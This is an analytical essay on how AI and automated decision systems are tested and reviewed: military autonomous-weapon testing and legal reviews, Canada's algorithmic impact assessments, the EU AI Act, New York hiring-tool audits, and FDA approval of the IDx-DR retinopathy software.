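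The memorandum also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, with publication only "where appropriate". It defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions. An ordinary test can measure reliability in this sense, but robustness is much harder to show because nobody can draw a random sample of all the conditions the planners did not intend.

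### What military testers can and cannot show

In September 2025 the US Department of Defense's testing office published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, which acknowledges these difficulties. It warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, subjective or untestable, and that "black box" components make performance unknown in untested scenarios. It also says that when no human controls a system, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

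According to an estimate in the guidebook, an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, bystanders, enemy actions and other conditions. Just thirty conditions that can each be present or absent, such as rain, snow or smoke, have more than a billion combinations, and testing them all at one per second would take about 34 years.

Testers can cover these combinations selectively, and one established method is to choose tests so that every pair of settings occurs together at least once. For 30 yes-or-no conditions, eight tests are enough. If smoke and low sun together make the drone mistake a tractor for a tank, at least one of the eight will include both. But the method can miss a failure that occurs only when smoke, low sun and snow are all present and, like a stress test, it doesn't give an error rate.

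An enemy makes sampling harder still. Advisers to benefits claimants may learn which words help a claim, but an opposing army will work hard to make the drones fail. It might disguise its tanks as lorries, which could make the drones miss them, or park them among farm vehicles, which could get civilians killed. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests against adversaries who take countermeasures. A team that plays the enemy can find weaknesses before the real enemy does, but its success rate does not predict the real enemy's, because the enemy may find better methods.

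Armed forces also change how they use a weapon. The guidebook's example is the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews later learned to use against moving vehicles. The crews could adapt because they were choosing and tracking the targets. If a commander sent the tank-hunting drones after supply lorries, the old tests would provide almost no evidence of how the drones would perform. Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review if the targets, algorithms, environment, mission or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved.

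One method the guidebook recommends, runtime assurance, relies less on predicting everything in advance. A separate, simpler program monitors the system and intervenes if it crosses a limit, for instance by ending the mission if a drone leaves its assigned area. Testers can check this program much more thoroughly than the learned one. The method works for limits that a simple program can measure, such as position and time, but a program that could reliably recognise civilians would be as hard to test as the learned one.

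### Testing AI agents for military command

Testing is harder if the system is an AI agent, which pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own tools and sources of information. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO military bodies. They identified eight assumptions behind these practices and argued that agents weaken all of them.

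Some of the assumptions concern what the tester can specify in advance. Testers normally group similar cases and test a few from each group. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that recommends moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another, and moving the unit that protects the main attack away an hour before the attack begins. A tester who grouped both under "moving a unit" might test only the harmless one.

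The agent may also decide which sensors and databases to consult. If it consults different sources in rain than in sunshine, a tester cannot easily tell whether the weather or the choice of sources caused a difference in its results.

Most tests also assume that repeated trials are independent results from the same system, but an agent that remembers earlier tasks may behave differently next week without any software update. Errors can also carry over from one step to the next, so testers have to examine complete runs rather than multiply the scores for single steps. For an agent that takes 20 steps, gets each one right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, multiplying gives about an 82% chance of completing the task without error, but that calculation wrongly assumes the steps are independent.

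Richard and colleagues conclude that test results can satisfy a military's process requirements without justifying the assumption that the system in use will behave like the one tested. Their evidence comes mostly from analysing documents. They ran no tests, they found their dozen interviewees through personal contacts, and classified programmes may already use better methods. The study therefore identifies gaps in published practice but does not show how often military agents fail. Some of the gaps would still affect classified tests, because they follow from how agents work. For example, an agent that changes as it stores memories may no longer behave as it did when tested.

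One recommendation is to make narrower claims, attach expiry conditions to the evidence, and name who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For instance, an army might approve an agent to recommend where to move supply units in one region, using a fixed list of databases, until the list changes or 90 days pass. This suits a legal review better than a general finding that the agent is reliable, because a lawyer can tell whether the army is still acting within the approval.

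### Weapons that learn in use

Most learning systems stop learning before anyone uses them. Some can keep adapting in use, which the guidebook calls dynamic learning and describes as not yet widespread. Test results for such a system are only "a snapshot", because it can change after testing. In the guidebook's example, an autonomous vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which might stop it from crossing a ploughed field. A system can also lose nearly all of its original training as it adapts, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

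A weapon that changes enough becomes a new S, so the old evidence no longer covers it. Similarly, states known to review weapons generally treat a modified weapon as new if the change could matter legally, and the ICRC holds that a state should review an approved weapon again after modifying it. There seems to be no reason to treat a change differently because the weapon made it rather than an engineer. But a weapon that changes slightly after every mission may never make a single change large enough to trigger a new review.

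Many writers therefore propose repeated reviews during use. In 2021 Tobias Vestner and Altea Rossi described one version in which the state would certify the weapon for a limited set of situations. Developers would then monitor it continuously and report to regulators, who could order corrections or reassess the certificate.

Article 36 limits what repeated reviews can do, because it requires a state to determine whether a weapon's use would be prohibited while it is developing or adopting the weapon. A state cannot meet that duty by deploying a weapon whose future behaviour it does not know and checking afterwards whether the attacks were lawful. The duty to take precautions also requires checks in advance, since a commander has to verify targets before an attack. Later reviews can supplement the first, but the first must already show that the weapon will stay within the law whatever it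 might learn before the next review.

The strictness of this limit depends on what the weapon can learn. A drone that learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving tank gets better at hitting a target it has already identified. The first review could cover this by testing the most extreme adjustments the software allows. A drone that learns which vehicles count as tanks could change whom it attacks, and testing every definition it might arrive at is practically impossible.

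Repeated reviews may also reveal a problem too late. Suppose the drones attack 20 targets between reviews, and what they have learned raises the share of unlawful attacks to 10%. On average, two of the 20 attacks would be unlawful, but there is about a 12% chance that none would be, in which case the reviewers would see a clean record. Reviewers could rerun a fixed set of old tests after each change, which would expose catastrophic forgetting but not a bad lesson about a kind of vehicle missing from those tests.

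For software that recognises targets, it is safer to collect data in use, retrain the software at home, and test the new version before sending it out. This is slower. Wood and Hamilton point out that models benefit from retraining on current battlefield data, and that testing one version can take longer than developing the next. But an army can shorten the delay by preparing its tests and reference answers in advance, whereas it has no good way to check what a drone learns during a mission.

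### Software that recommends targets

Some military software tells people what to attack but doesn't fire weapons itself. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network. Richard and colleagues describe it as letting agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" of the system. It is less clear that such software must undergo a legal weapons review.

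Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems, including those that suggest targets to their operators. The 2025 guidebook excludes decision aids that do not physically act. A program that suggests targets from inside a drone's control station therefore falls under the directive, while a separate program that sends the same suggestions to a headquarters may not. Other rules may still require testing of the separate program.

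Article 36 covers means and methods of warfare as well as weapons, so a state could reasonably treat software that produces lists of targets as part of its method of attack. The argument against this is that armies also use maps, spreadsheets and weather forecasts to plan attacks, and no legal office could review them all.

The Court of Justice of the European Union approached a similar question about credit scores by asking whether the lender draws strongly on the score. The same test would work here. If officers investigate each target themselves and use the software only to decide where to look first, a full review is less urgent. If they have a minute for each recommendation and approve nearly all of them, much of the distinguishing depends on the software, and reviewing only the missile would miss the main source of error. The review should then test the officers and the software together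 by planting some wrong recommendations in exercises.

### Secrecy, uneven practice and continuous review

Outsiders can rarely check how well these reviews work. Article 36, a British campaign group named after the provision, reported in 2016 that fewer than thirty states were known to have a review process. States have no duty to publish their reviews, and no international body checks them. Known review teams consisted largely of lawyers, who may not have the expertise to assess complex technical systems. The group also found no evidence that reviews had stopped states from adopting problematic weapons. A state that rejected a weapon in secret would leave no such evidence, but this secrecy also means that the reviews are not a proven safeguard.

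The United States publishes its directives and testing guidebook, which is more than many states do, but not the results for particular weapons. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the Directive 3000.09 review of any specific system. Some of this secrecy is necessary, because an enemy who knew the conditions in which a drone mistook tanks for lorries would exploit them. But a state could publish its test method, the type of reference answers and the acceptable error rate without revealing the failures. It could also give the full results to reviewers with security clearance who answer to neither the developer nor the officials buying the weapon.

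Wood and Hamilton propose reviewing weapons continuously throughout development. Militaries would place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, which could consult them as they build. They argue that if review starts only when a weapon is ready, the military falls behind the technology, and any defect found forces the company to redo every version built on the faulty one. Early advice would also give testers more time to collect evidence. If a lawyer waits until a month before delivery to ask how often the drones attack tractors, the testers may not have time to collect thousands of examples.

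The weakness is that companies would decide whether to ask, and they would have little reason to if they had something to hide. Advisers who have spent two years helping to design a weapon may also be reluctant to reject it, so someone else should make the final legal decision, using test cases the company has not seen. Continuous review would not address the problem of states that conduct no reviews.

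International rules could set a common minimum, but states have not agreed on any. In November 2026, countries at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to keep talking for two more years and to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil and six other countries had proposed starting negotiations on rules, but the conference decides by consensus, so any one country could block the proposal.

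## Algorithmic impact assessments

States can keep their weapons reviews secret, but a Canadian federal department must publish its assessment of an automated decision system before using the system on real people. Outsiders can therefore check how much of the assessment is about whether the system's decisions are right.

### Who has to complete one

Canada's scheme is based on an internal government policy, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It makes a senior official, usually the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, responsible for completing and publishing an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. According to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers about 97 institutions. It does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency or to national security systems, although the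 Secretariat wants departments to follow it for those systems where they can.

The directive covers systems that assist or replace an official's judgement in decisions affecting people's rights, privileges or interests. A program that recommended refusing the roofer would be covered even if an official made the final decision. A program that only checked whether applicants were over 18 would not be covered, because the law already sets that criterion. The directive's coverage therefore roughly follows the distinction between standards and rules.

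Departments answer the questionnaire when they start designing a system and again before launch, and they publish the second version. They must update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Under the Secretariat's guide, retraining is not a significant modification if the system still works largely as it did before. But a department has to test the new version to find out whether retraining has changed the decisions.

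### From answers to an impact level

The current version of the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk points make up the raw score. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of 169, gives a level from I ("little to no impact") to IV ("very high impact"), and the level determines the main safeguards:

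| Level | Score | Expert reviewers | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | May be automated | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | At least one | May be automated | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | At least one | Must be human | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two | Must be human | Treasury Board |

At Level II and above, the department must also tell people that it uses an automated system and explain each refusal to the person concerned. No level has a maximum error rate.

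Suppose the invented benefits agency were a Canadian department and its answers earned these risk points:

| Area | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 12 | 22 |
| System | 8 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 10 | 15 |
| Decision | 2 | 8 |
| Impact | 36 | 52 |
| Data | 28 | 55 |
| Total | 96 | 169 |

The raw score is 56.8%, which is Level III, so an official would have to make every final decision. With 61 of the 77 mitigation points (79.2%), the agency gets no deduction. With 62 (80.5%), its score falls to about 82 points, or 48%. If the level is based on the score after the deduction, as the rules imply, the system is at Level II and the agency can automate its decisions completely. One more mitigation point would therefore remove the requirement for an official to make the final decisions, and the agency could earn that point without showing that the system decides any claim correctly.

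The weights are also odd for a measure of impact. Questions about data can add up to 55 points, more than the 52 for questions about effects on people and the environment. A system with the maximum score on the decision and impact questions, and nothing elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36%, which would put it at Level II.

The Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they do not know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, where a low score earns no credit, but for risk questions it means that an unknown risk is scored as a low one. For example, a department that has never investigated how long the effects of a wrong refusal last would get the same score as one that has shown they are brief.

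### What the questions ask for

The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the full wording of the questions, a few of which concern test results. Before launch, a department must state whether it has assessed the system's performance for people of different genders, ages, races and languages, among other characteristics. If it found differences, it must describe them and state whether they are justified. It must also state whether it has tested the system for people with various disabilities, and describe the metrics it used to address bias.

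These questions concern differences between groups, so a department whose system was wrong in 20% of cases for every group could truthfully report no differences. The department is not asked for the overall error rate, the number of test cases or the source of the reference answers, though it could volunteer this information in a text box.

Many other questions cover only whether a process exists. The department is asked whether it logs officials' overrides of the system, but not how often they happen. It is also asked whether it monitors performance over time, but not what it has found, and whether the system can produce reasons, but not whether those reasons are faithful.

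Some answers would still help a tester. The department must explain how it checked that the training and test data represent the people it serves, which is relevant to distribution shift. It must also rate the harm of wrongly including or overlooking someone. That rating could help a minister decide how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful award, but it does not measure how often either happens.

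### An assessment of unemployment benefits

A published assessment from Canada's unemployment insurance programme gives an example of these answers. New information about a claim, such as an employer's corrected record, can require officials to recalculate the benefit. The programme has generated about 300,000 recalculations a year since 2013, and the number rose to more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict whether each recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It planned to close the "no change" cases so that officials could concentrate on the others.

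Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives the system 30 points and puts it at Level I. There was no peer review, and the department did not have to tell claimants about the model. The only performance figure is that the model "accurately identifies claims with no change in benefits" 90% of the time.

That sentence could mean that 90% of the cases the model marks "no change" need no change, in which case one closed case in ten is wrong. The department's *Reducing Employment Insurance Backlog* reports that the model had helped complete over 40,000 claims by July 2023. If it had closed all of them as "no change", about 4,000 would have been wrong.

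The sentence could also mean that the model recognises 90% of the cases that need no change. Suppose 500 of 1,000 cases need no change, and the model correctly marks 450 of them "no change". If it also wrongly marks 5 of the other 500 "no change", about 1% of the closed cases are wrong. If it wrongly marks 100, about 18% are wrong. Both error rates are compatible with the published 90%.

The department did not state how many cases it tested. Nine correct results out of ten would put the upper confidence bound on the error rate at about 39%, while 9,000 out of 10,000 would put it at about 10.5%. The department also did not state whether the test cases came from before or after the pandemic, when it had simplified its rules.

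The department said the worst error would be closing a case when the claimant was owed more money, but it gave no rate for that error and rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact". It justified its low ratings for effects on rights and on equality with the same paragraph about reducing officials' workload, which explains why the department wanted the model but has little to do with what happens to a claimant when the model is wrong.

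The department answered "no" when asked whether the system would make decisions or assessments requiring judgement or discretion, and this answer may have changed the system's impact level. It is hard to reconcile with the directive, which applies only to systems that assist or replace judgement. The department may have meant that recalculating a benefit is arithmetic, but the model predicts the result instead of calculating it, so that officials can skip the calculation.

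A "yes" would have added four points to the insurance model's score, judging by Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, which used the same version of the questionnaire for an AI assistant for payroll staff. Both departments apparently used an older version of the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which had a maximum of 126 risk points. The four points would have raised the score from 23.8% to 27%, which is Level II, and the department would have needed a peer review and a notice to claimants.

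A reader can learn from this document what the model is for, what kind of model it is, which error the department considers worst, and that the system cannot produce reasons for its output. But the document does not include enough information to tell how often the model closes a case in which the claimant was owed money.

The department's staff already manually check a random selection of the cases that the model predicts will need no change. If the department had published how many cases they checked and how many did need one, readers could have calculated an upper confidence bound on how often these predictions are wrong. Complaints would be a poor substitute for these checks, because claimants who don't know that a model closed their recalculation have little reason to ask about it.

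### What peer review adds

Peer review is the part of the Canadian scheme best placed to produce evidence about whether a system's decisions are correct. The Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* asks experts to check the department's answers against its documents, confirm the impact level, and examine the data, the model and the evidence of testing. If they find discrepancies that affect the assessment, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system launches.

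A reviewer of the insurance model would probably have asked what "90%" meant. They might also have noticed that the department claimed a mitigation point for using the information in a closed system, unconnected to any other, although it had said elsewhere that the model would connect to other IT systems.

Only systems at Level II or above get a reviewer, so a department that understates a system's risks can keep it at Level I and avoid having its answers checked. The Secretariat could close this gap with little extra work by having an outsider check the score of every system within, say, five percentage points of Level II.

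Reviewers also work "without necessarily replicating the outputs", and under the guide they get access to the model only where possible. A review may therefore confirm that the department tested its system without confirming the result. A reviewer of the benefits agency's system could choose 59 files at random, have independent officials decide them and run the system on the same files. If the system made no errors, that would directly support the agency's claim of a 5% error rate. This would add only modest work to a review that the Secretariat expects to take one to three months.

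The department selects the reviewers and may pay them. The guide treats payment as a possible conflict of interest and recommends experts from outside the department. A reviewer who depends on such contracts may still hesitate to advise against launching a nearly finished system, though publication makes it riskier to overlook an obvious flaw.

A review can also go out of date. In January 2022 Canada's immigration department published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) for a system that sorts visitor visa applications from abroad. The accompanying review dated from 2018, before the directive existed, and the department acknowledges that the review does not cover all of the directive's considerations. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *CIMM* (2023) lists the system as Level II and the assessment as one of seven the department had published by December 2023. The guide now calls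 for reviewers to record the model version, so a reader can at least check whether the review covered the version in use.

### Impact and accuracy in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act separates the question of whom a system could harm from the question of how accurate it is, while Canada's questionnaire mixes them. The Act classifies systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits as high-risk, so the invented agency would have duties concerning both harm and accuracy if it were in the EU.

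Article 27 requires public bodies and some private ones to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe how and how often the body will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer and how humans will oversee the system. It must also describe what the body will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. Like the Canadian questionnaire, it does not have to include an error rate.

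The accuracy duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and makes the provider declare the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose. A provider therefore has to choose something like p before the test, and a customer can see the result. But "appropriate" is itself a legal standard, and the Act gives no number for it.

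Before putting the system on the market or into service, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For benefits systems, the provider carries out this check itself. An agency that built its own system would be both provider and user, so it would choose the threshold, run the test and declare that the system had passed. A regulator could examine the documents later, but by then the system might have refused thousands of claims.

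Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed these duties for such systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so there is no record yet of what providers declare or how regulators interpret "appropriate".

### Audits of hiring tools in New York

Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The test must be a calculation rather than a questionnaire. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

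The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8. The law does not set a minimum ratio.

This gives the public a test result, which Canada's questionnaire often does not, but the result does not show whether the tool chooses the right people. A tool that selected candidates by lottery would have ratios close to 1 in a large sample. A tool with a low ratio might be discriminating, or the groups might differ in a qualification the job requires. An auditor could tell these two cases apart only with reference answers about which candidates were suitable, and the law does not require any.

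For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers decide whether theirs do. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an employer with no published audit is hiding one or does not need one.

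Official enforcement has been weak too. The city department responsible for enforcing the law looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In an audit of the department published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

### What a questionnaire can achieve

The main criticism of impact assessments is that they measure how much harm a system might do, not whether its judgements are right. The Canadian documents support this criticism, because an agency could answer every question honestly, earn most of the mitigation points and publish the result without knowing its system's error rate.

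The questionnaire is meant to decide how much scrutiny a system needs. It makes sense to base that decision on potential harm, and so to demand stronger evidence for disability benefits than for parking permits. But the scrutiny then has to include evidence about whether the system's decisions are correct, and Canada does not require a published error rate even at Level IV. The Secretariat could require one from Level II upwards, along with the number of test cases, the source of the reference answers and the upper confidence bound. AIGS Canada asks for more, including continuous monitoring and mandatory safety cases, in *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

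The score itself deserves little weight as evidence. The scheme's designers have repeatedly revised its criteria and scoring (World Privacy Forum, 2024). The maximum has risen from 126 to 169, so 30 points on the old scale are not comparable with 30 on the new one.

The written answers are more useful than the score. To write them, a department must specify what the system does, whom it affects and what role officials play, which supplies much of S, C and J before anyone designs a test. Veterans Affairs Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* covers an AI tool that summarises medical and service records for officials deciding disability claims. The department stresses that the tool makes no decisions, but if a summary left out that the roofer can sit for only an hour, an official could refuse the claim without noticing the omission. The description of the tool's role therefore shows that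 a test has to cover the officials and the summaries together.

Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes that the department missed. Readers can see the ambiguous 90%, the doubtful answer about judgement and the contradictory answers about connections to other systems because the insurance department had to publish its answers. The sub-postmasters had no comparable document about Horizon. A claimant's lawyer who reads that staff randomly check the insurance model can ask for the results of those checks.

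## Approval of medical AI

Before selling diagnostic software in the United States, a company usually has to give test results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether they are good enough. Medical devices therefore provide a long public record of a regulator judging whether learning systems are reliable. By contrast, a Canadian government department can publish an impact assessment that contains no error rate.

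### The legal test and the three routes

American law requires "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective. Under the FDA's regulations, a device is safe if its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended, with adequate directions and warnings. It is effective if it will give clinically significant results in a significant portion of the patients it is meant for. Both findings must rest on "valid scientific evidence", which includes well-controlled trials. Weaker studies and well-documented case histories also qualify if qualified experts could fairly conclude from them that the device is safe and effective, but isolated case reports and unsupported opinions do not. The regulations set no maximum error rate p or confidence level c, so the FDA has to choose both for each type of device.

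What a company must prove depends on the device's risk and on whether a similar device already exists. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes three risk classes, from Class I (low) to Class III (high), and three main routes to market:

| Route | Typical device | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) notification | Moderate risk, similar to one already on the market | The device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one |
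| De Novo request | Low or moderate risk, of a new type | Rules for the new type can give reasonable assurance |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | High risk | This device is itself safe and effective, with clinical evidence |

Most AI devices have reached the market through 510(k) review, in which the FDA compares a new device's intended use, technology and test performance with those of a device already legally on the market. The FDA relies on an earlier decision about that type of device rather than deciding from scratch whether the new one is safe and effective. For many new types, it made the earlier decision by granting a De Novo request. When it grants one, it writes "special controls", requirements that every later device of that type must meet.

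### The trial of IDx-DR

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should. IDx-DR is software that examines photographs of the retina taken in an ordinary doctor's office. It reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see a specialist, and no doctor has to check the images. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo route in April 2018. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the agency had authorised in any field of medicine.

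*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind that decision. IDx, which makes the software, paid for the trial, and the FDA advised on its design. A contractor locked the software before the trial started and kept IDx from seeing the results until the data were final.

Between January and July 2017, the researchers enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Partway through, the researchers began seeking out patients with high blood sugar, because they needed enough people with retinopathy to measure how often the software missed it.

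For the reference answers, professional photographers took three-dimensional photographs that covered more than twice as much of the retina, and also scanned its thickness. Three experienced readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's answers. The scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 patients, only six of whom the readers had identified from the photographs. The main results use the photographs alone. Adding the scans to the reference answers lowered the software's estimated detection rate from 87.2% to 85.9%.

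The researchers fixed the criteria for success in advance. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom a test detects, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the test clears. The trial had to show, with 97.5% confidence for each, a sensitivity above 75% and a specificity above 77.5%. The main results covered 819 patients:

| | Software reported disease | Software did not | Total |
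|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| No disease | 65 | 556 | 621 |

Observed sensitivity was 87.4% and specificity was 89.5%. A statistical model that allowed for the extra high-risk patients gave a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, with lower confidence bounds of 81.8% and 88.3%. The trial therefore succeeded on both measures.

The paper's abstract gives a higher threshold, a sensitivity endpoint of 85%, and reports that the software exceeded it. So does the FDA's summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces. The estimate of 87.2% exceeded 85%, but the lower confidence bound did not. The trial therefore supports a claim, with 97.5% confidence, that the software misses at most about 18% of patients with the disease, but not a claim that it misses at most 15%. Anyone who relies on a published threshold should check whether the estimate or the confidence bound had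 to pass it.

The software detected all 16 patients with the most advanced form of the disease, but with so few patients, this result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 17%.

Eight of the 900 patients did not complete the procedures, and the main results leave out another 73. According to Abràmoff and colleagues, 40 of these had no completed grading from the reading centre, and the software rejected the images of the other 33 as too poor. (The FDA's summary divides the 73 into 35 and 38.) Ten of the 33 had the disease, but the software did not clear them, and under its instructions, doctors should retest or refer such patients. When the researchers assumed that the software had been wrong about all 40 patients without a completed grading, sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with a lower bound of 76.7%, which was still enough to pass.

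The 73 patients were not a random sample. About 48% had clouded lenses or lenses that nobody could grade, compared with 10% of the 819 patients in the main results. Black patients made up 47% of the 73 and 28% of the 819. The paper reports no significant difference by race, but chance alone would produce a gap that large only once or twice in 1,000 trials. Among the 819, race had no significant effect on accuracy, but only 12 were Asian, so the trial could show almost nothing about that group.

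A nearly identical version of the software had achieved a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, ten percentage points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues give several likely reasons for the difference. In the trial, novices took the photographs, the patients were less selected, and the readers had better pictures than the software did. In the laboratory, the readers had graded the same images that the software analysed, so disease that was invisible in those images could not count as a miss.

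The FDA accepted a device that missed about one in eight of the cases it was meant to detect. It reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly, so later screening would give doctors another chance to find it, and that a false alarm leads only to an eye examination that the patient should have every year anyway. Direct examination by an eye specialist also misses cases. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which specialists detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading standard.

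### What would carry over to a legal judgement

The benefits agency could copy most of this procedure. It could lock the system, fix the criteria for success in advance, and have an outside body hold the results. Ordinary staff in ordinary offices could prepare the files, and the agency could add extra cases of kinds that are too rare in a random sample. The agency could count every file the panel could not decide as an error and see whether the system still passed.

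IDx-DR has separate detectors for individual signs of disease, such as small haemorrhages, and another program combines their outputs. A benefits system could similarly have separate components for the conditions in the statute, and the agency could test each one.

The reference answers are much harder to copy. Better photographs help readers judge more accurately whether the retina is damaged, which is a physical fact, but no scan of the roofer's spine could establish whether the roofer is "unable to work".

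The FDA's tolerance for missed cases depends on the patient being able to have another test in a year. A claimant without an income may not be able to wait that long. The benefits agency could make its errors less harmful by copying the use of IDx-DR, which sends every positive result to a specialist. The agency's system would award clear claims itself and send every proposed refusal to an official. A mistaken proposal to refuse would then only delay the claim, as long as the official really reviewed the file. The agency would need a separate limit for wrongful awards, because nobody would check the awards.

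### How typical this evidence is

IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counts 1,614 entries in the 4 September 2026 update of the FDA's list of AI devices. The FDA authorised 331 of them in 2025, more than in any earlier year, according to MedTech Dive. More than three-quarters are for radiology.

Few of these devices have public evidence as good as the IDx-DR trial. In 2021 Eric Wu and colleagues reviewed the FDA's public summaries of 130 AI devices. For 126 of them, the companies had reported only retrospective studies, which test software on existing records. A prospective study enrols patients after the researchers have fixed the plan. The summaries for 93 devices reported no evaluation at more than one site, and only 17 of the 130 mentioned performance in different demographic groups.

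Four years later, John Lin and colleagues found much the same in a larger review of 691 devices that the FDA had authorised by mid-2023. Only 53 of the devices' summaries (7.7%) reported a prospective study, and more than 95% gave no demographic information about the patients.

These reviews cover public summaries, and the FDA sees more than it publishes. A missing subgroup result may therefore mean that the company did the analysis but the summary omits it. Even then, a hospital cannot tell whether anyone tested the device on patients like its own. Such testing can matter a great deal, as hospitals that adopted the Epic sepsis model found.

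Recalls give some evidence of what happens after authorisation. In 2025 Branden Lee and colleagues linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. The share of devices recalled, about 6%, is not an error rate, because a recall may correct only a minor software fault, and a device that gives wrong diagnoses may never be recalled if nobody checks its answers.

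### Does similarity to an older device show anything?

Critics of the 510(k) route argue that showing a device is like an older one does not show that either works. The U.S. Supreme Court observed in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that the process focused on equivalence rather than safety. Small losses can also build up along a chain of comparisons. If the first device detected 87% of cases, and each successor detected two percentage points fewer than the one before but still counted as equivalent, the fifth successor would detect only 77%.

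The usual defence of this route is that the evidence required should match the risk. A program that moves urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's list can do less harm than one that diagnoses patients by itself, and requiring a full trial for every small update would delay improvements. Evidence under this route is not always weak, as the later history of eye-disease software shows.

IDx obtained 510(k) clearance for a new version of IDx-DR in 2021. According to Innolitics, the company stated in its summary that the changes did not affect clinical performance, and referred to the 2018 trial. Relying on that trial is reasonable if the changes had no effect, but the trial cannot show that they had none. When the company, by then called Digital Diagnostics, moved to a handheld camera that takes one lower-contrast image per eye, it ran a new prospective study at eight primary care sites. *Mitigation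 of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes this study.

FDA also cleared a competitor's device, AEYE-DS, through 510(k). FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* records that the agency found it substantially equivalent in November 2022, under the regulation it had created for IDx-DR. That regulation's special controls require clinical data from the expected conditions of use, with confidence intervals. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of AEYE-DS with more than 1,200 patients in total. However, the special controls do not set a minimum sensitivity, so they do not guarantee that a device will perform as well as IDx-DR.

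The radiology software company Harrison.ai asked the FDA in October 2025 to exempt four types of radiology AI from 510(k) review under certain conditions. The company argued in *Closing the AI innovation gap* that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, far less than in Europe, and that regulation is the reason. The Radiological Society of North America acknowledged the problems the petition identified but opposed the exemption as inadequate and potentially harmful.

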